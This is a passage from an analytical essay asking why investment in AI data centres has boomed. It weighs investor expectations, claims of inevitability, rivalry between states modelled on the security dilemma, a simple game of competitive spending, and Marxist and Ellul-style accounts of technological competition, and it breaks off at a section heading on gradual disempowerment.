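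Small changes in expectations can have large effects on these valuations. A standard formula puts the value of a company at D/(r − g), where D is the cash it can pay its owners next year, r is the return they demand and g is the expected yearly growth of the payments. With D at $100 billion, r at 8% and g at 4%, the company is worth $2.5 trillion. If investors raise their estimate of g to 5%, it is worth $3.3 trillion. A plan to spend $185 billion can therefore raise a company's market value by more than the plan costs if investors believe it will increase growth.

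Investors don't always believe in AI spending. In October 2022 Meta said it would spend more, partly on AI and partly on virtual reality, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value in a day. Zuckerberg cut the plan in stages, and in February 2023 the shares rose 23% in a day after Meta announced lower capital spending and a large buyback. Meta's cuts contributed to the dip in cloud companies' spending in 2023. This is good evidence that share prices influence spending, even at a company whose founder can outvote all other shareholders, although in this case they pushed spending down.

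Since then, investors have also distinguished between companies. EMARKETER's *Meta’s $600 billion AI bet tests investor patience and market faith* describes shareholders as rattled by Meta's plans and its vague promises about what the money would buy. When Meta and Alphabet both raised their spending forecasts at the end of October 2025, Meta's shares fell 11% in a day and Alphabet's rose. Alphabet had cloud customers who were paying for AI. Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026) reported that major investors were moving money to protect themselves against a crash.

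Share prices therefore amplify investors' existing views of AI. They can make a boom much bigger, but only after something else has changed investors' minds.

### Selling the inevitable

AI companies can win over hesitant investors by telling them that AI is coming whatever anyone does. In *The inevitability fetish*, the blogger jodi7768 calls such claims "essential to their fundraising", since investors would otherwise hesitate to put billions into a technology whose uses are still unclear. The money then pays for chips and data centres, which make the prediction look correct.

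Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, break the process into steps. If people believe the future is certain, a risky investment looks necessary. A local setback, such as a town's refusal of a data centre, looks like a delay that more money can overcome. People can keep believing the promise even when its date moves, much as believers can keep expecting a second coming. People who might have opposed the technology try to make it fairer or safer instead, which leaves the decisions about money to the companies.

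The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure any of this. It also treats work on AI safety, calls for regulation and consultation with affected communities as further distractions that help the companies. If almost any response counts as helping them, it is hard to see what evidence could prove the argument wrong.

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that fashionable talk raises money. In 2001 Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau published a study of 95 companies that had added "dotcom" to their names in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than expected, whether or not the companies did much business online. But talk of inevitability can also weaken a particular firm's case to investors. If somebody is bound to build advanced AI, many firms probably can, and competition may leave none of them with much profit.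 A firm that wants money must also argue that the winner will take most of the market and that it is likely to be the winner.

OpenAI raised billions while warning investors in its for-profit arm that it might never make a profit, and that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". It was less modest about the technology, adding in the same warning that it might be hard to know what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.

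Experiments published in 2012 by the psychologist Kristin Laurin and colleagues suggest that presenting a change as inevitable doesn't always disarm opposition. They told volunteers that cities were going to lower speed limits. Compared with a comparison group, people who thought the change was certain liked it more, as if making the best of it, while people who thought it very likely but not certain liked it less. If people react to AI the same way, claims of inevitability calm those who fully believe them and annoy those who see a chance of stopping it.

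The second reaction now seems common. Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, lists tax cuts, subsidies and other favours that technology billionaires have won from the American government, but also sees growing resistance to them. Belief in inevitability may matter more in Washington than among the public. Technology and Society quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Allen, who wrote that influential people's belief that technology drives history "has real consequences", even if the belief is wrong.

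### Did nobody ask for it?

More than a billion people use AI, which counts against the theory that nobody wanted it. Businesses are also paying for it. Alphabet's revenue from products built on its generative models grew nearly 800% in the year to early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Timcke argues that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was overvalued at $61 billion with annual revenue of $5 billion, but he also reports that by the middle of 2026 its annual revenue had reached $47 billion and its valuation about $965 billion. New Left Review's claim that use at work "is not soaring and may even be slowing" now looks wrong.

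The order of events also counts against Jacobin's argument. ChatGPT attracted roughly 100 million users within about two months of its release in November 2022. The steep rise in capital spending came more than a year later, so the companies were at least partly responding to demand.

Still, these users did not ask for the buildup in the sense that matters to Blakeley. Many pay nothing, and using a free chatbot doesn't show that someone would pay what it costs to run. Others get AI without choosing it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, compares this with the spread of cars in central Europe, where many people disliked them until the 1930s. Governments and manufacturers built motorways, offered tax incentives and dismantled the alternatives until it was hard to live without a car. He expects something similar once AI is built into every phone's operating system.

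Demand for a service is little guide to who should own it or how fast it should grow. People wanted electricity in 1930, and got it from private monopolies in some places and city utilities in others. So the claim that "nobody asked for it" is false about AI itself, but closer to the truth about spending nearly a trillion dollars in a year, which no electorate has voted for and payments from today's customers don't yet cover.

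### Why AI and not the metaverse

If monopoly profits, spare cash and excitable shareholders were enough to drive the AI buildup, the money might have gone to some other technology. Vertesi and her colleagues provide a good test of this, though they don't quite treat it as one. They write that by 2022 investors had plenty of cash and were looking for the next big thing, and that attempts to build a market around cryptocurrency and the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds, had failed. ChatGPT then gave investors the opportunity they were looking for.

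The metaverse had nearly everything that political economists cite to explain the AI buildup. Meta, a very rich company with a near-monopoly in its own field, backed it, and Zuckerberg presented it as the successor to the mobile internet and renamed the company after it. Meta's virtual-reality division lost almost $14 billion in 2022 alone. Yet few people wanted to spend their time in virtual worlds, shareholders rebelled, and the other tech giants never joined in on a similar scale. Two years later, the owners, their cash and their motives were much the same, but AI could now write, program and answer questions well enough for people to use it every day.

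Usefulness is not enough to attract investment either. Achaogen, a California company, won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and went bankrupt the following April. Doctors badly need new antibiotics but reserve them for difficult infections, so a good one sells slowly. Investors have largely abandoned the field, although the science is promising and the drugs would save lives.

AI attracted so much capital because it was increasingly capable and potentially very profitable for whoever owned it. Money went to AI rather than virtual reality because AI's abilities were improving. Investors found those abilities much more exciting than a cure for drug-resistant infections because AI might help companies save on wages and keep a dominant market position.

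### What a government could change

Anyone who accepts this account will look for ways to change what owners gain from building. Ending the tax write-off would make servers only slightly more expensive. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo propose a more targeted measure, an extra tax of about 10% only on using machines for tasks that people do nearly as well. They estimate that this would raise employment by 1.14%. A tax office would struggle to identify those tasks, especially as AI keeps improving.

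A tax on computing power would be easier to collect. Michel objects that it would raise costs for every business that uses AI, drive data centres abroad and bring in too little money to pay for new social programmes. The last objection matters only if the tax is meant to raise revenue. For a government trying to slow the buildup, a shrinking tax base would be a sign of success, unless the data centres had just moved to another country.

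Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson include stricter enforcement of competition law among nine proposals for steering AI towards helping workers. Stricter enforcement could raise or lower total spending. Breaking up the largest companies would leave each with less money but create more rivals that fear falling behind. Rules that make it easy to switch between AI providers look more promising, because they reduce the reward for spending heavily to lock customers in. A regulator could also stop chipmakers from financing their own customers. New Left Review gives the example of Nvidia, which planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, a large buyer of its chips.

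Public ownership can mean holding shares in AI companies or owning the data centres directly. ITEP describes proposals to make large AI companies give shares to a public investment fund. Norway's oil fund already holds small stakes in most of the big technology companies, which has made Norwegians richer without giving them much say over data centres. Such a fund would gain when AI companies did well, so it might make a government less willing to restrain them. A public body that owned the data centres could decide how many to build and who may use them, but it would have to find the money and the engineers.

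Lenders have more immediate power, and governments regulate them. According to New Left Review, data-centre loans typically run for five to seven years and the whole sum must be repaid or refinanced at the end, when the chips may be almost worthless. Bank regulators could require borrowers to repay while the chips still have some value, or make banks hold more capital against the loans. Credit controls can work very fast. In March 1980 President Carter authorised the Federal Reserve to restrain consumer lending. People cut their borrowing so sharply that the controls helped cause a recession, and the government dropped them within months. Tighter rules on data-centre loans would hit companies that depend on borrowing, such as CoreWeave, much harder than Google or Microsoft, which could then buy the sites their weaker rivals had to sell.

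## The case from state power and national rivalry

Tax offices and bank regulators will slow the AI buildup only if their governments want it slower, and many governments want it faster. Some scholars and officials therefore attribute the buildup to rivalry between states. They think governments push for more AI capital because each fears what a rival would do with a lead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for this view in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks studies AI safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, which prepares AI training data. They start from the fact that no world authority protects states from one another, so each looks after its own strength relative to its rivals'. If AI comes to do much of the world's work, they expect a country's power to depend on how many advanced chips it has. They also worry that far more capable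 AI could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or stop its missiles, leaving the enemy unable to strike back. On this account, governments will compete even if none wants to dominate, and a voluntary pause by companies can't change that.

### The security dilemma

The reasoning is much older than AI. Political scientists call it the security dilemma, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. For example, a navy that can protect its own country's trade can also cut off another country's.

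Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. A railway built only by Britain would make India easier to defend, while one built only by Russia would make it easier to attack. If both countries built, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no safer than before, but still much better off than if Russia had built alone. The memo therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

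How much trust restraint requires depends on what a country could lose. Suppose each of two governments values the outcomes at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it builds alone, 2 if both build, and 1 if only the other builds. Both like mutual restraint best. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, a government does better by holding back when

4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which means p > 1/2. Now suppose that falling behind would be a catastrophe, worth −10 instead of 1. Then p must be above 12/13, or about 92%. Neither government has become greedier, but restraint now takes almost complete trust. So anyone who convinces a government that second place means ruin makes it much more likely to build.

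Trust doesn't help if a government would rather build alone than have both sides hold back. Building is then its better choice whatever the other side does, at least if the two face this choice only once.

Jervis thought the security dilemma was mildest where defending is easier than attacking, and where each side can tell the other's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI. A government can photograph another country's data centre from a satellite, but it can't tell from the picture whether the processors are drafting insurance letters or looking for flaws in its power grid. As for the first condition, nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

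### What governments contribute

Subsidies are the most direct form of state support. The American CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for chip factories. China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry in May 2024, according to *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024). In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) in financing over five years. The European Commission wants to put €20 billion into "gigafactories" that would house 100,000 AI processors, according to a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the big technology companies.

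Governments are also customers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Cheap land and power can matter more than cash to a company waiting for a grid connection. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy picked four of its own sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. Several Chinese provinces have cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips.

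The American government has also begun to take shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants it had already promised. Nitzberg (2026), in *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies*, reported in July that the Commerce Department would make shares a condition of further funding. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, wrote that Nvidia could be next. Taking shares in return for a grant adds no money to the buildup and makes the grant less generous. But a government that owns part of a chipmaker gains when chip sales rise, so it has another reason to keep the boom going.

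Companies sometimes propose government ownership themselves. The journalist Sherri Wang (2026) reports in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* that OpenAI has discussed giving the government a 5% stake. The company hoped to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and who shares in AI profits. This looks more like a company seeking goodwill than a state driving investment.

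Governments also arrange investment deals through diplomacy. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was in turn one of the first backers of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres in the United States. At a summit in February 2025, France announced about €110 billion in investment pledges, mostly from private and foreign investors. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes agreements that the Chinese state has brokered to build data centres in Chile and Peru.

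Most direct public spending on AI is small compared with what companies spend. The Pentagon's AI request for 2024 was less than 1% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending that year. Europe's €20 billion is far less than Amazon alone spent in the third quarter of 2026. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare today's investment with the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of American GDP. The five American cloud companies will spend between 2% and 3% of GDP in 2026, though some of that money goes abroad and some has nothing to do with AI. Customers, shareholders and lenders pay for most of this spending, unlike the Manhattan Project, which taxpayers funded.

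State support can still have a larger effect than the amount spent suggests. A permit that arrives two years early may be worth more than a grant, and lenders take bigger risks if they expect the government to rescue the borrower. AI Now argues that talk of a race makes the leading AI firms look too strategically important to fail.

Fear of rivals is a poor explanation for the timing of the buildup, since American officials were worrying about Chinese AI by 2017, seven years before the cloud companies' spending took off. It is a much better explanation for the buildup's spread across countries. France and Saudi Arabia have little prospect of owning the world's most profitable AI company, but they have good reason to want computers that no foreign government can switch off. Nvidia encourages this aim, which it calls "sovereign AI", and AI Now points out that selling to these countries gives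 Nvidia customers beyond the big cloud firms.

According to Phenomenal World, Xi Jinping tried to cool AI investment in 2025 because many new data centres were underused and Chinese officials feared a price war like the one among electric car makers. If Xi had believed that the loser of an AI race would lose everything, he would probably have tolerated some idle data centres.

### How companies used the race

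AI Now and Transformer think companies promoted the idea of a race because it brings them public money and keeps regulators away. AI Now reports that opponents of regulation cited the race to argue against a federal privacy bill, a 2022 package of competition bills and a bill to make companies accountable for their AI systems. None of these passed at the time, though the privacy bill also ran into a dispute over whether it should override stricter state laws. AI Now says the same argument has more recently helped companies win subsidies and public investment.

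Transformer describes two cases in which American technology executives invoked competition with China. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he told them that if they restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, Chinese companies would get ahead.

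*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development with protecting American values, and that some senators then took up the idea.

Schmidt's work is the clearest example of advice becoming policy. He chaired a national commission that in 2021 warned about China's progress and called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much military spending on AI. Jason Matheny, who had worked on the commission, was among those who then helped prepare the Biden administration's chip export controls of October 2022. These controls took a huge market away from Nvidia, which has lobbied against them ever since, while Anthropic wants them tighter. Both companies say their preferred policy would help America win, so the race story serves more than one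 business interest.

Other links are weaker than they look. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that his company, Scale AI, won a $249 million defence contract. The testimony can't have won the contract, which came in January 2022, because Wang didn't testify until July 2023. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reasons concerned its design.

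The companies did better in 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, and used the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in other big AI companies' replies. The strategy appeared that July with "Winning the Race" on its cover. It promised fewer regulations, quicker permits and more government purchases, but not the change to copyright. Appointments gave the industry another route to influence, since Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had come from Scale AI.

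Transformer discloses its own connections to this history. The article relies on research that its writer helped produce, and the magazine's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded think tanks that influenced Biden's policy.

### Is there a race?

Companies clearly used the story of a race, often to their own advantage, but that doesn't make the story false.

China's policies are evidence against the story that states are racing to build superintelligence. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence. It is about getting AI into ordinary industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards general AI. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state project to build such a system would probably require. *Superintelligence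 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also finds that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. It adds that America isn't consistently racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China.

This is fairly good evidence, but most of it comes from published documents, and a government that was racing might keep that secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. China did publish *The New Generation AI Development Plan* in 2017, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba also say they want to build general AI, although Chinese companies have far less money for it than American ones.

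People also mean different things by an AI "race". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military victory from economic victory, which it compares to securing oil. The evidence that China is not rushing to build superintelligence is much stronger than the evidence against a contest for chips, customers and military uses of AI, all of which both governments openly pursue.

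AI lobbyists can't be the only source of American fear of China. The first Trump administration's 2017 security strategy already treated China's economic rise as a threat, and the government soon barred its agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. According to Axios reporters quoted in Transformer, senior Biden officials brought up China in "every background conversation". If they were using the fear only as a public excuse, they would probably have mentioned it less in private, although conversations with reporters are not very private.

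*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers worried about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. They treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, although Google had only wanted to win at Go.

Sincere belief and self-interest can also go together. Werner thinks venture capitalists and companies that sell to the military are mostly pursuing profit. But she finds that the early writings of Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, show a deep conviction that the winner in AI takes everything.

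A mistaken belief about a rival can start an arms race. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed the following year that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States still built about 1,000, and by around 1970 the Soviet Union had even more.

Werner fears something similar with AI, because Chinese leaders can hear what American companies tell American senators. If those leaders come to believe that second place means permanent subjection, they will build faster, and the Americans will feel vindicated. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's response as a snowball effect that has already begun. China's 2024 chip fund partly fits this pattern. Beijing set up its first such fund in 2014, long before the American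 controls, but the 2024 fund was about as large as the first two combined.

### An arms race in a technology of general use

Researchers at Cambridge University object to the phrase "arms race". The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) compares AI to electricity and telecommunications, which economists call general-purpose technologies because almost every industry can use them. If one country's hospitals get better software, other countries' hospitals lose nothing. Companies such as Google and OpenAI do compete for the same customers, but countries need not be rivals, and the essay suggests that people mistake the contest between companies for one between nations.

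The essay is most persuasive about countries other than the United States and China. The metaphor implies that countries such as Britain or Vietnam must pick a side. The essay argues that they should instead identify the chips, data and models they can't do without, and reduce their dependence on any one supplier. It recommends open models, public purchasing and strict competition law.

Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, also rejects the phrase "arms race". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports his argument that military spending on AI is growing much more slowly than weapons spending does in an arms race. But he thinks the competition does look like an ordinary security dilemma.

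He seems right, because a technology doesn't have to be a weapon to frighten people. The railway to Seistan could have carried wool and passengers, but it worried the British army because it could also have carried Russian soldiers. General usefulness can even make the dilemma worse, because rivals can tell much less about what a country is doing from its data centres than from its missiles.

### Agreements, and acting alone

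If rivalry between states drives the buildup, an agreement between the United States and China could change its pace, because each could give up a possible lead without fearing that the other would take it. Rendall and his colleagues see checking compliance as a key difficulty, and they expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A limit on the size of data centres would be easier to check than most other limits on AI, because a gigawatt site needs power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to hide.

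Measures by one state alone would be fragile. If Washington capped the size of data centres, every Chinese advance would become an argument for lifting the cap, and the next president could lift it. Patell and Guest examine the related problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use a huge lead in AI to threaten their survival. A public promise is believable only if breaking it would do the country more harm than good, and a decisive lead might be worth more than any reputation. Leaders and their intentions also change. Patell and Guest still think partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war, because rivals don't know whether such a lead is possible or whether America would abuse it.

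The risk of slowing down first depends on how far ahead a country is. Jervis observes that a state that would be safe even if cheated can wait and see what the other side does. Around 1950, American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that their country was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. President Truman sided with those who thought it was not. The United States can now slow down at less risk than China can, because American companies do most of the spending on AI.

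A state can also make its rivals' AI safer without waiting for an agreement. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have killed Americans too. For the same reason, Rendall and his colleagues want governments to share methods of keeping AI under control. Sharing these methods could make the buildup less dangerous, but it wouldn't shrink or slow it.

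## Is competition a force of technology or of capitalism?

Companies and governments that consider slowing down both worry that their rivals may carry on. Both explanations of the buildup rely on this worry, since Ellul and Marx each thought that competitors who refuse better machines lose. They disagree about whether the pressure comes from technology itself or from capitalism. If it comes from capitalism, different rules about property and profit could relieve it.

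### How rivalry could fix the path of technology

Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (*Science, Technology, & Human Values*, 2015) explains how technology could follow a path that nobody chose, even if it has no will of its own. The article proposes a theory called military-economic adaptationism, in which military and economic competition pushes societies onto such paths.

The theory applies only when societies use different technologies and institutions, some of these bring more wealth or military strength than others, and competition is harsh enough that societies with less effective methods either lose ground or adopt better ones. Effective methods then spread, whatever people think of them. Ellul said much the same about efficient techniques, but he seldom explained why they prevail.

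A technology can spread without being good for people. In *AI Governance*, a later handbook chapter, Dafoe points out that the change from foraging to farming did not obviously improve human lives. Many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than foragers, but farming fed far more people on the same land, so farmers could outnumber their neighbours and push them aside.

The theory also implies that competition constrains societies more in some matters than in others. It should strongly influence steelmaking but have little influence on music or burial customs, which hardly affect a country's strength. It should also matter more when rivals are evenly matched. Consistent with this, countries over the past two centuries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when it was concentrated in a few.

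Dafoe thinks this can settle part of the old debate about choice. In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa observed that scholars who study a single factory or laboratory tend to find people making choices, while those who survey whole centuries tend to find technology driving events. Both can be right, because any one firm may be free to refuse a technology, but if others adopt it and grow, the industry changes much as it would have anyway.

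Apple spent only about $13 billion on capital equipment in its 2025 financial year, far less than the big cloud companies, and in January 2026 it agreed to build its next AI models on Google's Gemini. Apple had a real choice about how much to spend, but it now depends on models that Google trained in its own data centres. Its restraint probably affected who built the data centres more than how many were built.

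Apple also shows that competition can leave a company a lot of freedom. Because its phones are so profitable, it could stay out of the AI spending contest for years and still be one of the most valuable companies in the world. Rich companies that say they had no choice but to spend are often exaggerating.

### Copying before the defeat

In Dafoe's theory, selection can be vicarious, meaning that leaders see what happened to others, expect the same to happen to them, and change before anyone defeats them. Without this, his theory would seem much too slow to explain a boom that began in 2024, because natural selection works through death, and few countries or giant companies die for lack of a technology.

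His example is the Meiji Restoration in Japan. Japanese officials knew that Britain had beaten China in the Opium War of 1839–42, and in 1853 American warships arrived to demand access to Japanese ports. In 1868 a group of samurai took power in the name of the young emperor Meiji. Within ten years the new government had abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription, opened a railway, and ended the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords in public. One of its slogans was "rich country, strong army". Japan's leaders dismantled their own class's way of life because they thought a foreign power would otherwise conquer the country.

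Japan's reformers still had choices about how to modernize. They modelled the navy on Britain's and the army first on France's and then on Prussia's. The state built silk mills and other factories, and sold many of them to private owners in the 1880s. The case can be cited as evidence for technology as the driver, because the reformers were officials who wanted guns and railways, not investors looking for profit. It can also be cited as evidence for capitalism, because the American ships had come partly to open up trade.

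Selection in the AI buildup has been almost entirely vicarious. No country has lost a war, and no big cloud company has gone bankrupt, for lack of large AI data centres. Japan's leaders could see what had happened to China, but today's executives and ministers have mostly forecasts to go by, and these can be as wrong as the forecasts of a missile gap were. This weakens the case for autonomous technology, because Dafoe's mechanism works through beliefs, which people can dispute.

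### A spending game

Competition can lead two firms to spend more than either would like. Suppose, for example, that firms A and B can each spend 100 or 200 on AI capital, and they split a market worth 900 in proportion to their spending. The table shows what each has left after paying for that capital.

| | B spends 100 | B spends 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A spends 100 | A 350, B 350 | A 200, B 400 |
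| A spends 200 | A 400, B 200 | A 250, B 250 |

Spending the second hundred costs A 100 and brings in 150, so A gains 50 whatever B does. B can make the same calculation, so both spend 200. Neither firm has made a mistake, but each ends up 100 worse off than if both had held back.

Suppose a government charges a levy of 60 on a firm's second hundred of spending. A firm that spends 200 then has 340 left if its rival spends 100, and 190 if its rival spends 200. If it spends only 100, it has 350 or 200 left, so it does better to hold back. Any levy above 50 has this effect, and neither firm ends up paying it. But if B is in a country without the levy, B will spend 200. A still does better to hold back, because it has 200 left rather than 190, but its share of the market falls from half to a third, and it would soon complain to its government.

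If the firms can spend any amount, each tries to maximise

900x / (x + y) − x,

where x is its own spending and y is its rival's. Each then spends a quarter of the prize, or 225, so together they use up half of it. Dafoe cites this as a typical result for contests between two players. With n equal firms, total spending rises to (n − 1)/n of the prize, which is 80% for five firms.

Real rivals may do worse, because they can misjudge the contest they are in. Dafoe mentions a joke among economists that the quick way to raise $100 is to auction $10 and make every bidder pay, including the losers. A bidder at $9 who is outbid at $10 would rather bid $11 and lose $1 than stop and lose $9, and the rival then faces the same choice.

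### Where the numbers come from

Engineers can explain some of the numbers in this game. A large model needs a certain number of chips, and the scaling laws give a rough idea of how much better it will get with more. But the rule that a firm spending twice as much as its rival gets twice the market share also depends on customers. Suppose many customers are content with a slightly worse model, so that market shares follow the square root of spending. A firm that spends 200 against 100 then takes about 527 instead of 600 and has 327 left, less than the 350 it would have had by holding back. Holding back is also better if the rival spends 200, so the race ends even though the chips are the same.

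The prize of 900 depends partly on what AI can do, but also on copyright, labour law, and what a winner may charge customers who find it hard to leave. Interest rates, tax write-offs and the patience of investors affect what the second hundred costs. Competition law influences the number of firms, and it could also make it illegal for A and B to agree to spend 100 each.

Rivalry matters more than private ownership. A single owner of both firms, whether a private monopolist or a government ministry, would spend 100 on each and keep 700 instead of 500. Two ministries whose budgets depended on their shares of the 900 would behave just like A and B. Capitalism very reliably produces rivals who keep what they win, but other systems can produce them too.

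The game leaves out the customers, who may gain from a contest that costs the firms money, which is the usual argument for competition. The market may also grow as the firms spend more. If it were worth 1,300 when both firms spent 200, each would have 450 left and neither would wish they had both spent less. So rivalry traps the AI companies only if extra spending mostly moves customers from one company to another. Some of it does, but AI has also become much more useful since 2023, and the market has grown with it.

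### Capital that drives itself

A Marxist would object that the game assumes firms that have to win or shrink, when their existence is the main thing to explain. In *Capital* (1867), Marx describes a circuit, M–C–M′, in which an investor uses money (M) to buy commodities (C), such as machines and people's working time, in order to end up with more money (M′). A tailor who sells a coat to buy bread has what he wanted once he has eaten, but the investor's circuit has no such stopping point because each round ends with money that can start the next.

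Marx calls value in this circuit an "automatic subject" and treats the capitalist as little more than its representative. Even a very rich owner who stops reinvesting will lose to those who continue. On this reading, capital is the system that drives itself, and technology is its means of growth. This closely resembles Ellul's account of self-augmenting technique and has a similar weakness, since capital can't want anything either. But Marx does identify a human motive, which is the owners' fear of losing to competitors.

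The best evidence for the Marxist reading predates industrial machinery. In *The Origin of Capitalism* (1999), the historian Ellen Meiksins Wood built on Robert Brenner's comparison of English and French farming. Many English tenants in the sixteenth century had to compete for leases, so a farmer who couldn't raise output risked losing the land. Most French peasants had more secure rights to their land and could farm as their parents had. The two countries had broadly similar technology, but English farmers were under much more pressure to improve it. Historians still argue about how well the comparison holds. If Brenner and Wood are right, economic competition came from rules about land and began before industrial machinery.

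Financial pressure is harder to find at the top of some AI companies. Shareholders can't vote Zuckerberg out of Meta, yet he spends about as heavily as managers whose shareholders could remove them. A Marxist can reply, correctly, that his fortune consists of Meta shares and would shrink if Meta fell behind, but he could lose most of it and still be immensely rich. Ambition and fear of missing out seem to drive his spending as well as financial pressure.

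Some critics blame economic growth rather than capital. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that an economy devoted to endless growth will produce AI that serves growth instead of human wellbeing. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and adds, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". Their remedies include capping resource use and treating AI as common property.

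A cap would work like the levy in the spending game, and a rival who escaped it would pose the same problem. Blaming growth is also different from blaming capitalism, since Soviet planners, who had abolished private capital, were at least as devoted to growth as American shareholders.

### What the Soviet Union copied

Ellul argued against the Marxists that socialist states pursued the same techniques. In 1918, for example, Lenin urged Soviet managers to study the methods of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed workers' movements to speed them up. Soviet planners took the steelworks at Gary, Indiana, as a model for Magnitogorsk, and Ford helped them set up a car factory at Nizhny Novgorod. Hugh Cooper, an American engineer who had worked on the dam at Muscle Shoals, advised them on a huge dam across the Dnieper.

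In a speech in February 1931, Joseph Stalin told factory managers, "We are fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries", and said the Soviet Union had to close the gap in ten years or go under. This is an unusually pure case of vicarious selection. It also shows that Ellul's answer leaves out rivalry between countries, which the Soviet Union still faced after giving up private capital.

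The Soviet case can help to tell the explanations apart, because Soviet leaders competed with the United States in weapons while Soviet factories had little competition at home. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit and matched American nuclear weapons, but many families waited years for a telephone. If technique simply drove itself, the country's civilian technology should have advanced along with its military technology, and if only capitalism drove technique, its rockets should have been as poor as its telephone service. In the 1960s the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov designed a national computer network to help plan the economy, but ministries guarded their own data and budgets, and in 1970 the leadership declined to fund the full network.

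The technology kept pace where there was a rival, which is roughly what Dafoe's theory predicts. But the Soviet Union was only one country and was poorer than the United States. Western export controls also held back its computers, much as they hold back Chinese AI chips now.

Some Marxists have an answer to Ellul. In the 1940s Tony Cliff argued that the Soviet Union was a kind of capitalist firm, because military competition with the West forced its rulers to keep accumulating factories at their workers' expense. The description is apt, but it defends the Marxist theory by broadening the meaning of "capitalist". If every state that arms itself under pressure counts as capitalist, Cliff and Dafoe are describing the same process. States also copied one another's chariots and siege engines thousands of years before capitalism existed.

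### Gradual disempowerment

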